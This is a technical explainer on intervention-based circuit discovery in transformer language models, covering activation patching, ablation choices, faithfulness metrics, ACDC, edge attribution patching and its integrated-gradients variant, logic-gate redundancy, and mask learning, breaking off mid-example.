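# Intervention-based methods for discovering circuits in neural networks

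## Circuits, interventions and ablations

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that suffices for one behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence correctly. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Engineers choose how a network learns, but the learning sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody can read them like a program. If a few dozen components account for a behaviour, researchers can at least study them one by one.

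The usual way to find a circuit is to take a trained network, remove components and see how the output changes. Other methods make the removal part of an optimisation. They learn which components to replace, retrain the network so that it needs fewer of them, or hold components fixed while the network learns. Both approaches use the same few concepts, and most work on both is about transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

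### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Between input and output, the model carries a long vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP block takes the residual stream as input ("reads from" it) and adds its output back ("writes to" it).

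Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after those heads add their output. Because the stream is a sum, the input of a head in layer 9 contains the outputs of layers 2 and 8 as separate terms. A component is therefore directly connected to every component in earlier layers.

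This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. Each node is a component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, and each edge carries one node's output to another. Information flows only forwards, so the graph has no loops. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The claim always depends on how they drew the graph and tested the subset. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task.

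The candidate set is the collection of nodes or edges that a method may keep or discard. Its size depends on the granularity, or how finely the researcher divides the network. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks give 156 candidate nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses edges instead and counts about 32,000 in the same model. Researchers can also use single neurons or weights as candidates, or count the same head at two token positions as two candidates. Even the 144 heads alone have $2^{144}$ subsets, roughly $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to test, so every method takes some kind of shortcut.

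### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit in a language model performs a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced by hand how GPT-2 Small completes them.

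They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names in the sentence. That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which measured plain accuracy, found that GPT-2 Small was right on only 79.7% of its IOI prompts.

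Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main path has three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name Mover Heads, near the end of the model, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the correct answer, and others that matter only when the Name Mover Heads are removed.

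### One activation patch, in three passes

Looking at a head's activations, the numbers it outputs, shows at most that information is present, and the model may not use it. To test whether a particular head matters for "Mary", researchers therefore intervene by changing a value inside the model and checking whether the output changes. An intervention is any deliberate change to a network's internal values or weights, made to see or shape its effect.

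The standard intervention in this field is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one except that the decisive information is different. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted the prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object. The running example becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer flips to "John". They describe three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output:

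1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value stored in pass 1. Everything later in the model recomputes from there.

They then express the head's effect as a fraction of the largest change one would normally expect. With LD for the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John":

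$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4. The patch has moved the output by 2.1 out of a possible 7, an effect of 0.3. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads produces a map of which heads matter, but the map can omit some of them. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads on this task and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads.

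Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects which components it can find. In the pair above, both prompts mention the same two names and repeat one of them, so patching could miss a head that only detects that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These sentences also remove the duplication, which leaves them without a single correct answer.

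### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, which pastes clean activations into a corrupted run, is called denoising. The reverse, pasting corrupted activations into a clean run, is called noising. Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether they are necessary for it. The two are not symmetric, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a small thought experiment in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

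Two components, A and B, might feed a third, C, that works only if both carry the right signal. Noising either one then breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs the right signal from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one alone has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who uses only noising or only denoising will therefore miss part of one of these two structures.

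The "or" case occurs in practice. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, started copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of such backups as "or" gates, and admit that these fit poorly with the usual definition of a circuit and the usual ways of finding one.

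A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of the clean computation before it. Denoising one late component can therefore be enough to restore the answer, even if a dozen earlier components computed it. A successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which may be much smaller than the whole.

### What to put in place of a component

An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Later components still need an input, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's output. Four kinds of replacement value are in use.

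The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zero. But zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. If a head's output normally hovers around a non-zero average, later components may depend on that average as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they instead used the component's mean activation over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. A mean over ordinary IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, because that is true of every sentence. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to keep the grammar intact.

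A learned constant is also a single fixed vector per component, but an optimiser chooses it, typically to minimise the damage to the model's output. The last kind of replacement is an activation from another prompt, usually the matched corrupted one. Researchers call this resample ablation, interchange ablation or patching. Only this kind inserts a value that the model actually produces on some input, which is roughly why Conmy and colleagues prefer it to the other three.

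Some older work instead added random noise to the embeddings of the input tokens and used the activations from that run. Zhang and Nanda suspect that this puts the model in states it never otherwise enters. With noise, one Duplicate Token Head appeared harmful to the task on two of their three measures, although the earlier manual analysis had found that it helps.

Researchers can ablate either a node or an edge. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component. Ablating an edge changes that output for only one later component, by replacing a single term in the sum that forms the component's input. Edge ablation is more specific but usually takes more compute.

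### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers also use ablation to test a proposed circuit. They either replace everything outside the circuit (a keep-only test) or replace the circuit itself (a removal test). Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output in the keep-only test matches the full model's output.

A keep-only test can be run in two ways. One feeds the model the clean prompt and puts corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit. The other feeds it the corrupted prompt and puts clean activations into the circuit's components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the second version lets the clean signal spread through edges outside the circuit, whereas the first confines it to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also distinguish tests that preserve all outgoing edges of a selected node from stricter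 tests that preserve only the edges the method selected. The score also depends on the replacement value, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the test that produced it.

A common score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{full model}}}$$

For Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, the gap between model and circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87%. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the correct answer. Its gap was only 0.1, which is better by this measure alone, but further knockouts more easily revealed that it omitted components the model uses.

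The logit difference is easy to interpret because it depends only on the logits of the two names. A component that raises both equally has no effect on it, which is useful when studying how the model chooses between them. But this narrowness can also make a broken model look partly restored. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in a denoising experiment the unpatched model gives the wrong name a much higher logit, so a patch that merely breaks the model, bringing the two logits closer together, raises the difference towards zero. With the invented numbers used earlier, a change from −3.5 to 0 would count as an effect of 0.5, even though the patch restored nothing.

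The main alternative compares whole probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of a circuit's distribution $Q$ from the full model's distribution $P$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where $i$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the full model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and that the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

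$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226$$

Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the result to about 0.311. In the same example, the logit difference is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for the model and $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for the circuit, so the circuit recovers about 18% of the model's logit difference.

Suppose a circuit is more confident than the model and gives "Mary" a probability of 0.97. It recovers 158% of the logit difference, which could be mistaken for an excellent result. Such circuits do occur, because some heads reduce the logit difference and leaving them out inflates the score. The KL divergence is about 0.053, which is small but not zero, because KL divergence counts deviations in either direction as errors. With a real vocabulary, it also counts every change in the probability of unrelated words, which a researcher interested in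 the two names may not care about.

### Two families of methods

Authors use the terms intervention, ablation and patching inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda use ablation to mean setting activations to zero, and describe patching as a more targeted alternative. Miller and colleagues regard patching as one type of ablation, and ablation as one type of intervention. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats intervention, knockout and ablation as synonyms, and describes circuit discovery in general as "intervention-based".

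Every ablation is an intervention, so this report distinguishes ablation-based from intervention-based methods by how they use interventions. An ablation-based method takes a trained model and removes candidate parts of the circuit one by one, or estimates the effect of removing them. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works this way. An intervention-based method makes interventions part of an optimisation or of training.

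Mask learning keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each candidate component a number $m$ between 0 and 1. When the model runs, each component's output is $m$ times its own activation plus $(1-m)$ times a replacement value. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers together to keep the model's output close to the original while driving as many of them as possible to zero. The components whose numbers round to 1 at the end form the circuit.

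One way to find a circuit is to change the model's weights by training it further to perform the behaviour with fewer components. The resulting circuit is in the modified model, and the original model may have worked differently.

Researchers can intervene during training by holding chosen activations at fixed values and observing which abilities then fail to form or form differently. This gives evidence about what a behaviour needs to develop, which experiments on a finished model cannot provide directly.

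The border between the families is blurred, most of all around masks. Chen and colleagues write a single objective for one-by-one search, gradient-based estimation and learned masks alike. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the full graph, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit and $D$ for a distance between their outputs, it is

$$\min_{\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D(p_{\mathcal{G}}\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{C}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{G}|} \ge s$$

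The goal is to find the subgraph whose output stays closest to the full model's when the rest of the graph is replaced, while discarding at least a share $s$ of the graph. Learning a mask can therefore be seen as another way of solving the same ablation problem. Fast gradient-based methods estimate the effect of a removal using, up to sign, the slope of the output measure with respect to $m$ at the point where every candidate is fully present. They compute this slope once and rank the candidates by it, while mask learning recomputes it as the mask changes.

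Methods that alter the weights also rely on ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections (edges). It counts the remaining edges by interchange ablation, the same operation that a purely ablation-based search would use. These counts exclude the computation inside the adapter, so a smaller count does not by itself mean that the model does less computation.

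## Ablation-based search: ACDC and attribution patching

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) removes candidate edges one at a time and reruns the model after each removal. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients from a few runs to estimate the effect of removing each edge. Both are baselines for newer methods that learn a circuit.

### ACDC line by line

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts that elicit it and a metric to measure it, decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, and then patch until only the connections necessary for the behaviour remain. ACDC automates the patching. It needs the model's graph $G$, a set of clean prompts, each matched with a corrupted one, and a threshold $\tau > 0$. Before the search, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores every node's output.

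Let $D(H)$ be the average KL divergence of a subgraph $H$ from the full model, when $H$ runs on the clean prompts and every edge outside it carries its stored corrupted value. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set $H$ equal to the full graph $G$.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, which places every node before the nodes that feed into it. The output node comes first.
3. Take the next node $v$ in this order, and go through its parents, the nodes $w$ with an edge into $v$.
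4. For each parent, form $H_{\text{new}}$ by removing the edge $w \to v$ from $H$ on trial.
5. Run the model and compute $D(H_{\text{new}}) - D(H)$.
6. If the difference is below $\tau$, remove the edge permanently by setting $H$ to $H_{\text{new}}$. Otherwise put it back.
7. After the last node, return $H$ as the circuit.

In an invented example, $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.23. This increase of 0.03 is below $\tau$, so ACDC removes the edge. Removing the next edge would raise the divergence from 0.23 to 0.29, an increase of 0.06, which exceeds $\tau$, so ACDC keeps that edge.

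ACDC compares each removal with the current subgraph, so $\tau$ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each add 0.001, far below the threshold, raise the divergence by 1. Researchers therefore still have to check the faithfulness of the finished circuit.

Each trial takes one forward pass over the prompts, and the number of trials depends on how the researcher defines the graph. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small by giving each attention head three separate inputs: the query and the key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. With a single input per head, the same model has 11,611 edges. One run by Conmy and colleagues on the indirect object task (IOI), with a single input per head, took 8 minutes on an Nvidia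 A100 GPU. Larger runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

Starting the search at the output can save some of this work. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it receives can affect the output, so the search can remove its incoming edges without testing them.

### The Greater-Than result and the choice of settings

ACDC's best-known result, from 2023, is on a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so low numbers such as 05 are also valid. For this run, Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the task's own measure, the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and set $\tau$ to 0.01585.

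ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. An earlier manual analysis had already found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manual circuit. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

The outcome depends heavily on $\tau$, which has no natural value. On IOI, with KL divergence and $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. With $\tau = 0.00398$, it kept 443 edges. This circuit included heads that lower the score of the correct answer, which ACDC found only at very small thresholds, but also several heads that the manual analysis had not identified. The same trade-off appeared in the Docstring task, in which a four-layer model predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. At $\tau = 0.095$, ACDC kept 34 of 1,377 edges, with a KL divergence of 1.2. At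 $\tau = 0.005$, it kept 258 edges and the divergence fell to 0.33.

The researcher must also choose the order in which ACDC tests a node's parents. Conmy and colleagues normally started with later layers and, within a layer, with higher-numbered heads. On an induction task, where the model must continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, they got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so this difference comes from the search procedure and not the model.

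Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in the university course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, call ACDC's results poor compared with those of a learned mask. Atkinson sees ACDC as valuable mainly for the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and judge the algorithms against known circuits.

### Estimating every removal at once

Gradients offer a way to avoid thousands of separate runs. Michel, Levy and Neubig used them in 2019 to decide which attention heads to prune. They multiplied each head's output by a factor and calculated how steeply the model's loss changed as the factor moved away from 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted this head importance score (HISP, the P standing for pruning) to corrupted activations and to components other than heads. For a component $C$, $n$ prompt pairs $(x_i, x'_i)$ and an output measure $M$ such as the logit difference, the score is

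$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\left(C(x_i) - C(x'_i)\right)^\top \frac{\partial M(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

The bracketed term is how much corruption would change the component's output, and the gradient is how fast $M$ changes with that output. The researcher keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores.

EAP applies the same idea to edges. Neel Nanda described the underlying estimate, attribution patching, in 2023, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built a circuit-finding method on it. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and let $a_v$ be the input of $v$. The score is

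$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_v}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It treats $M$ as a straight line whose slope is the one at the clean activation, and follows that line to the corrupted activation. A negative score predicts that removing the edge would lower $M$. The full procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
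2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the outputs again and compute $M$.
3. Run one backward pass from $M$ and store the gradient at every node's input.
4. Compute $s(u \to v)$ for every edge and average it over the prompt pairs.
5. Keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

One backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A small change to this sum has the same effect whichever edge it comes from, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens because the method subtracts activations position by position. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library, CircuitKIT, that discards mismatched pairs by default for this reason.

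KL divergence from the full model is unsuitable as the measure $M$ in EAP. On the clean prompt, with nothing removed, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

EAP's estimates can be inaccurate even with a suitable measure. On the Docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of actually patching each edge and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). For some outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The effect grew more slowly along the way than at the start, so EAP's linear approximation overestimated it. Despite these errors, EAP recovered the manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

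### When the gradient at the clean prompt is zero

A straight line can also miss an effect entirely. Take the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ up to 1 and is flat from there on. Let the clean value be $x = 2$ and the corrupted value $x = 0$. The gradient at the clean point is zero, so EAP's estimate and the true change are

$$(0 - 2)\cdot f'(2) = -2 \cdot 0 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) - f(2) = 0 - 1 = -1$$

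EAP would rank this input as irrelevant, although corrupting it takes the output from 1 to 0. Taking the gradient at the corrupted point instead does not solve the problem. The slope there is 1, which gives an estimate of −2, twice the true change. The average slope between the two points does work. It is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and

$$(0 - 2)\cdot 0.5 = -1$$

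Hanna and colleagues applied this averaging to edges. They took it from integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring a model's input tokens, and called the result EAP-IG. If $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\!\left(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial a_v}$$

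The researcher runs the model on $m$ blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$, so the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean prompt. In the example, $x$ is then 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is −0.8. With fifteen steps, the estimate is −0.93.

Averaging recovers the exact change in the example because $x$ moves in a straight line. In EAP-IG, only the token embeddings move this way. Activations deeper in the model can follow curved paths, so the scores are still estimates. Hanna and colleagues found that the total error of these scores was not consistently smaller than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's scores correlated more closely with the true patching effects on all six tasks they tested in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG was also better at identifying the most important edges, roughly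 the top 50, which matter most for a small circuit.

A single edge can matter a lot in subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits contained many heads with no incoming edges. Hanna and colleagues removed all such nodes because they receive only corrupted inputs, which left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG gave the edge a high score and avoided the problem.

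Averaging did not help on every task. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching soon exceeded 0.8. The gap disappeared when EAP-IG used KL divergence instead. The gradient of KL divergence is zero on the clean prompt, but EAP-IG can use it because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean one.

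### Redundant edges and three kinds of gate

EAP estimates the effect of removing each edge while all others stay intact, and patching edges one at a time measures that effect directly. Neither reveals that two edges can substitute for each other. Chen and colleagues analyse this problem by describing circuits as combinations of gates, in which sender nodes $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed a receiver node $B$. In an AND gate $B$ needs both senders, and in an OR gate it needs only one, as in the two structures of Heimersheim and Nanda's thought experiment. Chen and colleagues add the ADDER gate, in which the senders' separate contributions add up.

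The group built each gate in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs a constant 1, and the next component applies a function to the sum $x$. The function is $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For ADDER it is $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $A_2$ outputs 1.5 instead of 1. Ablating a head sets its output to zero. The gates then produce these values:

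| Gate | Both heads active | Only $A_1$ | Only $A_2$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

As in the thought experiment, noising finds both edges of the AND gate but misses the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the ADDER gate, because each head changes the gate's output independently of the other head.

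ACDC uses noising, but it finds part of an OR gate because its removals are permanent. Suppose it tests the edge from $A_1$ first. The output stays at 1, so ACDC removes the edge. When it then tests the edge from $A_2$, the output falls from 1 to 0 because the edge from $A_1$ is already gone, so ACDC keeps this one. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly but contains only the redundant edge that was tested last.

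EAP finds neither edge. The OR function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals $\min(x, 1)$, and when both heads are active, $x$ is 2, where the gradient is zero. A researcher who trusts these scores will remove both edges and break the gate, although removing either edge alone appears harmless. Conmy and colleagues had already reported a similar result for their own OR gate, where ACDC recovered one input and HISP recovered none.

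Chen and colleagues conclude from such cases that methods based on linear estimates miss OR gates completely. But they tested EAP, and the conclusion does not obviously extend to EAP-IG. If the outputs of both heads rise together from 0 to 1 as the prompt changes from corrupted to clean, the average gradient of the OR gate is 0.5 and each head gets a score of −0.5. The AND gate gives both heads the same score, because its slope is 0 over the first half of this change and 1 over the second. In this idealised case, EAP-IG would detect both edges of either gate but could not tell the gates apart.

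### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues propose using noising and denoising together. In ACDC, the test for removing an edge then adds up two increases in divergence:

$$\left[D_{\text{clean}}(H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{clean}}(H)\right] + \left[D_{\text{corr}}(H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{corr}}(H)\right] < \tau$$

$D_{\text{clean}}$ is the divergence that ACDC normally uses. $D_{\text{corr}}$ is its counterpart for the corrupted prompts, with clean activations as the replacement values. In EAP, the researcher adds the gradients from the two prompts:

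$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \left(\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_v} + \frac{\partial M(x')}{\partial a_v}\right)$$

For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, the two gradients are 0 and 1, so the score is −2 instead of 0. This is twice the true change of −1, but doubling every score does not affect the ranking. Apart from this factor of two, the formula averages the gradients at the two ends of the path that EAP-IG follows.

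Running the two searches separately also allows edges to be sorted by gate. Chen and colleagues assign edges that only noising finds to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds to OR gates, and edges that both find to ADDER gates. This works only if the two circuits are similar in size, so they gave both the same number of edges. With ACDC, the rule also mislabels one edge of each OR gate. Noising keeps one of the gate's edges and denoising keeps them all, so one edge appears in both circuits and counts as an ADDER edge.

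The group tested the approach in GPT-2 Small on IOI, Greater-Than and a reflexive-pronoun task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They first checked the sorting on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. As the definitions predict, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one in AND gates, and clearly more in ADDER gates. In OR gates, removing one edge had little effect, which also fits the definitions.

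Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined search had left fewer working backups outside the circuit. The difference was largest for EAP. The combined search's circuits also varied less between repeated runs.

In the keep-only test, the combined search clearly improved only EAP. For ACDC, circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and denoising alone did worse. This is expected because one edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is therefore largely theoretical. It matters most to researchers who want to know everything that supports a behaviour, for example to disable it.

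The gates corresponded to known functions in the IOI circuit. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that all feed one S-Inhibition Head, while edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. However, real components are not strictly on or off, and a sender that blocks another sender's signal fits none of the three definitions.

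### Choosing a baseline

The methods differ most in how much compute they need. The table gives the approximate number of model runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 Small, with three inputs per head, and the number of edges each method finds when two are redundant. All entries assume noising.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Redundant edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HISP | 2 | 1 | Neither (scores whole components) |
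| EAP | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| EAP-IG, $m = 5$ | 6 | 5 | Both, in the idealised case |
| Patching each edge singly | 32,500 | 0 | Neither |
| ACDC | Up to 32,500 | 0 | One |

For large models, the choice of method depends almost entirely on compute. ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million edges, 49 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and each forward pass also takes more compute. The number of passes in EAP and EAP-IG does not depend on the number of edges. Seth and colleagues report that both scale to models with billions of parameters, and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

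EAP is still useful for a quick first ranking or when even five backward passes are too many. HISP is still useful when the circuit only needs to be described in terms of whole components. EAP-IG takes a few times as much compute as EAP and produced circuits at least as faithful on all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks. Both methods only estimate effects, so a keep-only test of the resulting circuit is essential.

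ACDC is best suited to small models and small sets of candidate edges, where it needs an acceptable amount of compute. It measures the actual effect of removing each edge, given the edges already removed, so it keeps at least one of two redundant edges. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the Docstring task. This makes ACDC practical in larger models, but ACDC cannot restore edges that EAP has discarded, and EAP may discard both of the redundant edges in an OR gate.

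## Learning a mask over a frozen model

ACDC keeps or removes edges one at a time and never revisits a decision. EAP scores every edge, but only with all the others intact. Mask learning adjusts the mask values for all candidate edges together, so the value of keeping one edge can depend on which others remain.

### The objective

For a candidate $i$ with mask value $m_i$, clean activation $h_i$ and replacement value $h'_i$, the frozen model runs on the mixture

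$$\tilde{h}_i = m_i\,h_i + (1-m_i)\,h'_i$$

Let $p_G$ be the output distribution of the full model and $p_m$ that of the masked one. In its simplest form, the objective is

$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_G\,\|\,p_m)\right] + \lambda \cdot \#\{i : m_i > 0\}$$

The first term measures lost faithfulness and the second counts the candidates that remain, weighted by the penalty $\lambda$. Removing a candidate lowers the total only if it raises the KL divergence by less than $\lambda$. Suppose one circuit has 300 edges and a divergence of 0.20, and another has 200 edges and a divergence of 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the totals are 0.50 and 0.45, so the smaller circuit has the lower total. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ they are 0.23 and 0.27, so the larger circuit does.

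Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of nonzero mask values, because a count is flat everywhere except where it jumps. Penalising the sum of the mask values gives a usable slope but handles redundancy badly. Take the OR gate $\min(x, 1)$ from the previous section, with $x = m_1 + m_2$ and zero as the replacement value. Keeping one input and dropping the other gives an output of 1 and a sum of 1. Keeping half of each gives the same output and sum, so the penalty does not favour either solution, and rounding both halves down breaks the gate. The count is 1 when one input is kept whole and 2 when half of each is kept, so penalising the count favours keeping one input and dropping the other.

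### The hard-concrete distribution

Louizos, Welling and Kingma found a way to keep the count and still have a gradient, which they published in 2018 as a method for training sparse networks. They make each mask value random and penalise the expected count. The distribution of $m_i$, called hard concrete, has one learnable number, $\log\alpha_i$. When it is large, the mask is usually 1, and when it is very negative, the mask is usually 0. Every training step draws a new mask in four operations:

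1. **Noise.** Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $L = \log u - \log(1-u)$, which is as often positive as negative.
2. **Sigmoid.** Compute $s = \sigma\!\left((L + \log\alpha)/\beta\right)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A low temperature $\beta$ pushes $s$ towards 0 or 1.
3. **Stretching.** Compute $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$, with $\gamma < 0$ and $\zeta > 1$, so that the range extends a little beyond 0 and 1.
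4. **Clipping.** Set $m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$.

Without the last two operations, the mask could approach 0 but never reach it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use the standard values $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta \approx 2/3$. With these and $\log\alpha = 0$, three draws come out as follows:

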